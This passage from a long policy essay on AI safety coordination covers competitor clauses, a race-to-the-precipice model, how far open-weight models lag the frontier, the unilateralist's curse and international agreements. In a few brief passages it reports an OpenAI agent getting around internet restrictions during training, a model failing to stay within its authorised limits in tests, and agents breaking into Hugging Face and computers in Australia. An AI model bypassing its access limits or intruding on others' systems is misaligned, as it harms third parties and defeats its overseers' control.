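Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor clauses could lower standards across the industry. In the first, one company drops its safeguards and many others follow. In the earlier example of ten equal developers, the total risk is 2.0% when all ten follow a policy and 3.75% if one abandons its precautions. If the other nine then relax until they are only slightly safer than the defector, at 1.8% each against its 2%, the total rises to 16.8%. That is close to the 18.3% they started from, although all ten may still have a published framework.

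A company that knew these numbers and applied OpenAI's clause faithfully wouldn't relax its policy, because the first of the nine to do so would raise the total from 3.75% to about 5.3%, which is surely a meaningful increase. But companies don't know these numbers, and one that wrongly assumes its customers' accidents would have happened anyway could believe it was meeting the clause's condition.

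The second kind of erosion can happen without any company defecting. Several companies each make a small change, and each judges the added risk acceptable relative to the current total. If 20 successive changes each raise total risk by 5%, it ends up 2.65 times as high, yet every company can truthfully report that it made little difference. This can happen because the clauses compare a model with whatever rivals are doing at the time, so the baseline moves with each relaxation. A fixed baseline would prevent it, because the second 5% increase would already put the total more than 10% above the starting point.

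Misjudging a rival's safeguards can produce the same drift. Suppose two companies have equally strong safeguards, but each thinks the other's are 10% weaker and lowers its own to match. Both fall to 90% of the original level, and to 81% if they repeat the mistake, though neither intended to undercut the other. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's doesn't help if OpenAI misjudges how strong those are, but its duty to share supporting information might expose the error.

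### A race that only one team wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Team i has a capability cᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution sᵢ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

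A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows all the capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses precaution s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It prefers to overtake whenever es is greater than Δ. The most precaution the leader can take without being overtaken is therefore

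s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. This resembles the first commitment in Anthropic's appendix, under which a clear leader uses its lead for safety until the lead is gone.

Teams take more care when they know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), again up to 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams know all the capabilities, it averages 67%, because the leader takes very few precautions when the race is close. Adding teams also raises the risk, to 80% with five teams that don't know any capabilities.

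In this model, only the winner's precautions affect the outcome directly. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and e = 1, the leader chooses a precaution of 0.3 and wins, while the other two may take none. The last team's recklessness makes no difference because it never builds the AI, but the runner-up's recklessness prevents the leader from taking more care.

Adding a law to the model shows which team is worth regulating. If the law forces the runner-up to take a precaution of at least 0.4, the runner-up can no longer overtake a leader that chooses 0.7, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 30%. Applying the same law to the last-place team instead leaves the chance at 70%. Each law would add one to an adoption count. The model therefore supports Anthropic's claim that careless rivals can set the pace, but only for rivals close enough to win.

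The model assumes one race, one winner and one chance of disaster, so a team that loses can't harm anyone. That may be reasonable for the first system capable of taking control of the world, but not for misuse or incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, which would give a company a reason to take precautions even in a close race.

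### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 while its rivals continued, which should be rare if careless developers set the pace. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August. In early September, it decided to limit access to the strongest hacking abilities of its new model, Astra, to a small group of testers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that decision alongside new or updated models from Meta, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic had designed its updates partly to refuse fewer requests on safety grounds, though fewer refusals can also mean fewer false alarms.

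Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company responded with a wider pause on training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

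These decisions count against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument, since a leading company held back without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. But the pauses don't show that a company would accept a lasting disadvantage. The August pauses were short, and by November OpenAI's best model matched Anthropic's on Epoch's index. OpenAI was also responding to failures of its own systems, which exposed it to lawsuits and investigations. It had less to gain by continuing than a company whose weak safeguards had not yet caused visible harm.

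A developer can also adopt a competitor's stricter standard. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts working inside the company, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for anyone else. This resembles the experiments in which people contributed more when they took turns and could see what others had done. But Altman responded to a promise rather than a completed action, and outsiders will have to check whether either company does what it promised.

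Embedded evaluators burden a company much less than a long delay, so the exchange is weak evidence that companies would match each other's pauses. Not every company joined in, either. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but didn't commit his company to anything in that post. Later that month, xAI did sign the White House accord, which called for outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

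## What restraint by others achieves once a model's weights are public

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause or restrict their models in 2026 because those models ran on computers the two companies controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights has no such control. Even a hosted service with very weak safeguards is easier to fix, because the company can add filters, ban a customer or take the model offline, and a new law can force it to do so.

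*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer permanently loses by publishing weights: the ability to detect and stop misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, choose who has access, and withdraw the model. Anyone can copy the model, pass it on and run it unmonitored. People who hold the weights can often undo safeguards built into the model, such as training to refuse harmful requests. They may not need to, because AISI met few refusals when it tested recent open models. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder.

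A later law or pledge doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. If xAI tightened the safeguards on its hosted models, the change would apply to every user, but a developer of open models can only improve the safeguards on its next model. It therefore has to take precautions before release, by testing the model, training it to be less dangerous or deciding not to publish it. On 1 December, Nvidia released a set of tools for such testing and training, developed with Microsoft and other companies (Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, though only at certain chokepoints.

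Developers that keep their weights private can't prevent others from publishing an equally dangerous model. They can only avoid making the capability freely available sooner. The value of their restraint depends on how long others take to catch up, and on what people do in the meantime.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by how long ago closed models, whose weights are private, had the same ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

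The "not significantly better" standard is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of eight points on the index suggests about the same lag, since the frontier advances 15 points a year and so takes just over six months to advance eight.

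Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

AISI measured hacking ability separately, comparing models' success rates on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier. Open models from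 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's tests.

AISI warns against generalising from these results. They cover only cyber capabilities, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. They also don't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its own cyber index, which combines about fifteen tests.

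Later figures range from about three to seven months. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, Barry reported a lag of six to seven months on cyber in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 leading the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Most recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

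| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Mid-year | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Mid-year | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
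| Raschka | December | General capability | 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend, partly because the lag depends on the day of measurement. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release this December.

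How far a model lags in general ability can also be a poor guide to how far it lags in a particular dangerous one. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro may trail by more on hacking than on general ability, because Moonshot scaled back its offensive cyber functions.

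Running a model requires suitable hardware as well as the weights. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips. Most people can't run such a model at home, but a well-funded group could rent the hardware, and smaller models catch up later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

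### What a few months are worth

Suppose that once a dangerous capability is freely available, it carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every month. If a closed developer reaches the capability first and publishes its weights at once, the chance of a catastrophe over the next 24 months is

1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21.4%

If closed developers keep their weights private and the first open model with the capability arrives four months later, the world is exposed for only 20 of the 24 months. Their restraint lowers the chance by 3.2 percentage points, to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. A six-month lag would lower it to 16.5%.

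The delay postpones the danger without removing it, so it reduces the risk proportionally less over a longer period. Over ten years, a four-month lag lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 70.1% to 68.8%. The calculation also assumes that the closed models cause no catastrophe while they are ahead, and that every frontier developer withholds its weights, because the lag ends when any one of them publishes.

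Defences can lower the risk for as long as they work. Suppose defenders start work when the first closed model shows the capability, and after four months they have cut the monthly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the cumulative chance of catastrophe over 24 months with and without these defences.

| Lag before an open model has the capability | No new defences | Defences ready after four months |
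|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 13.1% |
| 2 months | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| 4 months | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| 6 months | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 12 months | 11.4% | 5.8% |

In this example, the defenders' work matters more than the delay. The defences lower the chance by more than eight points even with no lag, while a four-month lag lowers it by three or four points, with or without the defences.

The delay matters much more if most of the danger comes before the defences are ready. Suppose the monthly chance is 5% until then and 0.2% afterwards. With no lag, the chance over 24 months is 21.7%, almost the same as in the original example. With a two-month lag it is 13.3%, and with a four-month lag it is only 3.9%, because the capability becomes public just as the defences are finished. Software flaws resemble this case, since they are dangerous until people install the fix and mostly harmless afterwards. Engineered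 diseases probably don't, because a few months is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine. If a defence takes years to build, restraint by closed developers achieves little beyond the delay itself.

### How defenders used the time in 2026

Firefox is the best documented case. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a dramatic change within a few months and attributes it to more capable models and to Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering their results.

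When GLM-5.2 came out in June, with roughly the ability of Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, Firefox's developers had already been using such tools for about four months. AISI means this kind of head start when it describes the lag as preparation time. Early access made it possible. Months in which a company keeps a model entirely to itself don't help outside defenders, though they may delay attackers.

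Fixing a flaw doesn't protect people until the fix is on their computers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users, and Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. The model turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use their head start to find more flaws may also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

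In August Z.ai tried to create a short head start of its own by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners access and strengthened the model's controls. It also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use the models most capable of hacking. If the risk is a constant 1% a month, a two-week delay lowers the total risk over 24 months by about 0.4 percentage points. The delay would help more if the partners used it to fix the most dangerous flaws that the model could find.

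Other preparations were slower. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were delaying the response.

In late October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures gave the month the name "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He thinks the effort to patch the internet has only accelerated, and he even reads reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. A count of disclosed flaws can't show whether he is right, because it rises both when defenders do well and when software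 is less secure.

Companies' own safety policies do little to ensure that anyone uses the time. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that they concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies, governments and operators of essential services would respond together if prevention failed. These organisations neglect joint preparation because it is a public good, so each can free-ride on the others. Mengesha proposes a public registry where they would file plans in advance, stating what they would do in a given emergency and what would trigger that response. The release of an open model with a known dangerous capability would be a natural scenario for the registry, since the lag gives months of warning.

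### Why one developer among many is likely to publish

The more developers there are that could publish a dangerous model, the more likely it is that at least one will. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each has to estimate, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgement, the action happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea.

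Suppose fourteen developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

Every developer in this example is right 95% of the time, yet publication is slightly more likely than not. The developer that publishes also tends to be the one that most overestimated the benefits. If the fourteen developers followed a majority vote instead, the chance of publication would be less than one in ten million.

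The figure of 51% rests on several assumptions:

- All fourteen developers are able to build the model.
- Each has the same 5% chance of publishing within the period in question.
- Their decisions are independent.
- One release does all the damage, so a second adds nothing.

If half the developers reliably promised not to publish, the chance would fall from 51% to 30%, so a count of promises would be informative here. It would be much less informative if some developers were likelier to publish than others. With one developer at 40% and thirteen at 1.6% each, the chance is again 51%, but promises from all thirteen cautious developers would lower it only to 40%.

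Independence is the most doubtful assumption. In the extreme case, all fourteen developers rely on the same evidence and make the same mistake, so either all publish or none does, and the chance that any publishes is only 5%. Governments can also influence many decisions at once. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba then released its newest flagship model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities. If a rule lowered every developer's chance of publishing from 5% to 1%, the overall chance would fall from 51% to 13%. One government's rule can therefore achieve more than several separate promises, provided it covers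 the developers most likely to publish.

The same reasoning can support publication. If a release would do more good than harm, having many independent developers is an advantage, because one of them will probably publish even if the others are too cautious. Whether having many developers is harmful therefore depends on whether open weights are dangerous.

### The case for openness

Defenders of open models argue that the added risk is small. Criminals already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools and hosted chatbots with safeguards they can get around, so an open model may add little to what they can already do. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones.

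If this is true, an open release makes little difference, which directly answers the argument about the least-constrained developer. But restraint also achieves less. Suppose existing tools already carry a 0.8% monthly chance of catastrophe, and free availability of the new model raises it to 1%. A four-month lag then lowers the chance over 24 months only from 21.4% to 20.8%. Closed developers' promises not to publish would still be a poor guide to the level of risk, but because most of the risk would come from existing tools.

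There is little evidence on how much risk open models add. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Hackers can run open models privately and adjust them, and the models can also be cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. But none of this shows how many attacks would have failed without an open model. To find out, researchers would have to compare attackers who have one with similar attackers who have only the alternatives.

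The added risk also depends on the order of releases. The first open model to reach a new level of ability may add a great deal of risk, while the tenth to reach that level adds very little. A good record for past releases is therefore weak evidence about a new model that can do something no earlier open model could.

Openness may also help defenders more than attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because guardrails had stopped American frontier models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated, noting that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

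This, too, answers the argument if the benefit is large enough, because better defences lower the monthly chance of catastrophe. Vetted access can provide part of the benefit without publication, as it did for Mozilla. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and no access programme is likely to include every organisation that needs access. The balance probably also depends on the type of danger. Defenders can use a hacking model to find and fix flaws, but a model that helps design pathogens doesn't give hospitals equally quick protection.

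Open models help researchers because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to a model's weights. Over time this research may produce better safeguards for every developer, but it doesn't contain a dangerous model that is already public. Open models also let organisations keep their data private and rely on a system that no provider can change or withdraw. A government should weigh these benefits against the danger, but they don't reduce it.

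Open models also make power less concentrated, which is mainly a separate benefit. If only a few companies or governments control the most capable AI, they can decide who may use it and on what terms. The Cato Institute sees open models as a safeguard against this control. Someone who considers concentrated power a catastrophic risk in its own right could reasonably accept more misuse to avoid it. But delaying publication by a few months would probably preserve most of this benefit, because a company is unlikely to entrench its power that quickly, and the delay would give defenders time to prepare.

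## States outside an agreement and laws that reach beyond borders

Delaying the release of a dangerous open model works only if every developer able to publish one takes part, and those developers answer to different governments. Governments can sign an agreement that commits each of them to the same precautions, or one government can pass a law that also binds foreign companies. Both approaches leave out some developers, either because their country hasn't signed the agreement or because the law can't reach them.

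### Who was missing from the summit declarations

Since 2023, governments have ended four global AI summits with a joint text. The number of signatories has roughly tripled, but which countries stayed out matters more than how many signed.

| Summit | Signatories | Leading AI countries that did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
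| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88, later 91 | None |

The Seoul figure is for the ministers' statement. Only ten countries and the EU signed a separate declaration by heads of government.

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At Seoul, ministers agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China took part but didn't sign, so the text that came closest to a common limit didn't cover the country with the second-largest number of AI models.

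The two countries that refused to sign in Paris gave nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and didn't address national security enough. A missing signature therefore doesn't show that a country's developers are careless.

The number of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date and on whether organisations are counted. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* counts all 91 as nations, although two are organisations. According to MeriTalk, the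 signatories include the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran.

That is the best coverage of any summit text, but the declaration is non-binding, and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it. Its seven themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth and trusted AI. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the summit as a decisive shift from focusing on AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. If the United States had refused to sign, the count would have fallen by one, and no developer would have had to change its precautions.

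Even an effective agreement can leave much of the risk in place if one country stays out. In the earlier example, ten frontier developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose an agreement cuts that chance to 0.2% in every country that joins. Six of the developers are in country A, three are in country B and one is in country C, while another 80 countries have none.

| Who stays out | Countries that join | Total risk |
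|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 83 | 2.0% |
| All 80 countries without a frontier developer | 3 | 2.0% |
| Country C | 82 | 3.75% |
| Country B | 82 | 7.2% |
| Country A | 82 | 12.1% |

With 82 countries in the agreement, the total risk ranges from 2.0% to 12.1%, depending on which country is missing. Treaty drafters can protect against the worst cases by delaying the treaty's start until particular countries have joined. But the table assumes that developers inside the agreement take the same precautions whatever happens outside it, and a country that stays out may lead them to change those precautions.

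### How an outsider can undo an agreement

Developers might move to a country outside the agreement. If country C stays out and two companies move there and drop their precautions, the total risk in the example rises from 3.75% to 7.2%, although the same 82 countries are still members.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters to escape a safety law. The best evidence that AI work moves in response to rules comes from export controls. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A company that rents computers abroad can leave its staff and offices in place, so computing may be the easiest part of AI development to relocate. But these companies wanted hardware they couldn't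 get at home, whereas a developer escaping a safety law might have to give up customers, a much greater sacrifice.

An outsider can also weaken an agreement by competing with its members. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Both views fit the race model described earlier, in which a leader can take more precautions when the runner-up is further behind.

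This evidence is about governments' willingness to talk, though, and doesn't show that companies dropped safeguards because of a foreign rival. Foreign competition didn't prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's short pauses in 2026, but it might prevent longer ones.

The last possibility is that a government develops frontier models itself. A law that relies on fines or access to customers would do little to constrain a military laboratory, which doesn't need to sell anything. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So far the danger is mostly hypothetical. All nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are companies, and the public evidence is about armed forces using AI, not developing frontier models. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council think tank says China's military has tried to speed up its decisions with AI (VOA's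 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would add only two to an adoption count, but it could cover most frontier developers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first dialogue on AI between the two governments in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

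*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts each government published, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House used the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government used "AI". Neither account commits developers to any precautions.

Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed AI should never take major military actions autonomously. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

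The Taiwanese report gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out three topics that the two sides could take up. The account, which is linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said there had been too little time for details in September. The topics were:

- a shared classification of risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
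- rules for reporting incidents, such as which ones to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to do so
- a place for AI in wider international talks, so that more countries have a say

The incident channel can't work without the second of these. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents did in Australia.

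The channel could be valuable in that situation. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might mistake the accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would currently reassure the other. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but the agents would already have escaped. The channel therefore lowers the chance that a failure escalates, but not the chance that a developer has one.

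A stronger agreement looks unlikely soon. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and McGuire suspects September's modest results are close to the most that current relations allow. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Paying reluctant countries to take part

A country may refuse to join an agreement because it thinks the precautions are not worth the burden. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) works out when an agreement can overcome this problem in cases where the lowest contribution determines everyone's protection.

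In their model, party i takes precautions qᵢ, and the common level of protection is Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ). The party's payoff is

Vᵢ = Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ)

where B is the benefit of protection and C the cost of precautions. Each extra unit of protection brings less benefit than the one before and costs more. Every party therefore has a preferred level, which it would choose if it could count on the others to match it.

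The parties first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the precautions that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Caparrós and Finus also assume that the parties always reach the best available equilibrium, though people in laboratory experiments often don't.

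If all parties are identical, they don't need an agreement, since each already wants the level of protection that is best for the group. If their preferred levels differ and they can't pay one another, no stable agreement improves on having none. Protection can rise only if the least willing party joins and does more than it wants to, but that party would then be better off leaving.

A numerical example with two countries shows how payments change this. Suppose each country's payoff is

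bᵢ(10Q − Q²/2) − qᵢ²/2

where b measures how much the country values protection. A reluctant country with b = 1 prefers a level of 5, and a keen one with b = 7 prefers 8.75. Without an agreement, the reluctant country's preference sets the level at 5. The level that maximises their combined payoff is 8.

| | Payoff without an agreement (Q = 5) | Payoff with an agreement (Q = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant country | 25 | 16 |
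| Keen country | 250 | 304 |

The agreement leaves the reluctant country 9 worse off and the keen one 54 better off, so both gain if the keen country pays the reluctant one between 9 and 54. With a payment of 20, for instance, the reluctant country ends up with 36 and the keen one with 284.

Caparrós and Finus proved a general version of this result. Whenever parties prefer different levels of protection and the right payments are possible, at least one stable agreement raises protection and leaves every party better off, including any outsiders. Each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of the surplus the agreement creates.

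More members can even make an agreement more stable. In an example from the paper, four parties have b values of 4, 5, 5 and 10. The three with the lowest values can't form a stable agreement on their own, because they don't gain enough from it to compensate each other. Adding the fourth makes the agreement stable, because that party gains enough to compensate the rest.

An agreement is most likely to be stable when one party is very keen on protection and many others want slightly less than the average. Stability is harder to achieve when a single party wants far less protection than everyone else. Cooperation would also achieve the most in that case, because the outlier keeps protection so low without an agreement. Caparrós and Finus call this the "paradox of cooperation", a phrase from earlier work on environmental treaties. If the least-constrained AI developer is in a country whose government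 wants far fewer precautions than the others, a stable agreement would be more valuable but harder to achieve.

The model leaves out rivalry, which matters greatly for AI. A keen country that compensates a reluctant one with money or advanced chips may strengthen its closest competitor. Helping the reluctant country with safety is less risky. In the two-country example, if better testing methods halved that country's cost of precautions, its preferred level would rise from 5 to 6.67 without any agreement. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could work this way, but only if the cost of testing is what holds developers back.

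The results also apply only when the weakest link alone determines everyone's protection. When countries' precautions add up instead, as they roughly do for accidents, stable agreements tend to be small, according to Caparrós and Finus, because even countries that want more protection are tempted to free-ride.

### One law for many developers

The main objection to this argument is that a law covering everyone who sells in a large market can bind developers whose own governments have signed no agreement. If one such law cut the risk tenfold at each of the ten developers in the earlier example, the total risk would fall from 18.3% to 2.0%, while the adoption count would rise by only one.

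The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Those powers took effect in August 2026.

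How far European rules protect people outside Europe depends on the precaution. A company can filter answers for European users and leave the filter off elsewhere. But if it secures a model's weights or trains the model to be less dangerous, it usually does so for every country, because making a separate European model would be expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this spread of European standards through the market. For catastrophic risk, the effect is strongest for precautions that a company takes before release.

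California has less need to apply its laws beyond its borders, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither condition depends on where a company is based. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so it applies to a Californian company with customers in New York. Illinois's SB 315 also targets large frontier developers.

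These three state laws mostly bind the same companies, but the second and third may still be useful as a backup. If California's were the only one, a single successful federal challenge in court could remove that legal constraint from every large American developer.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

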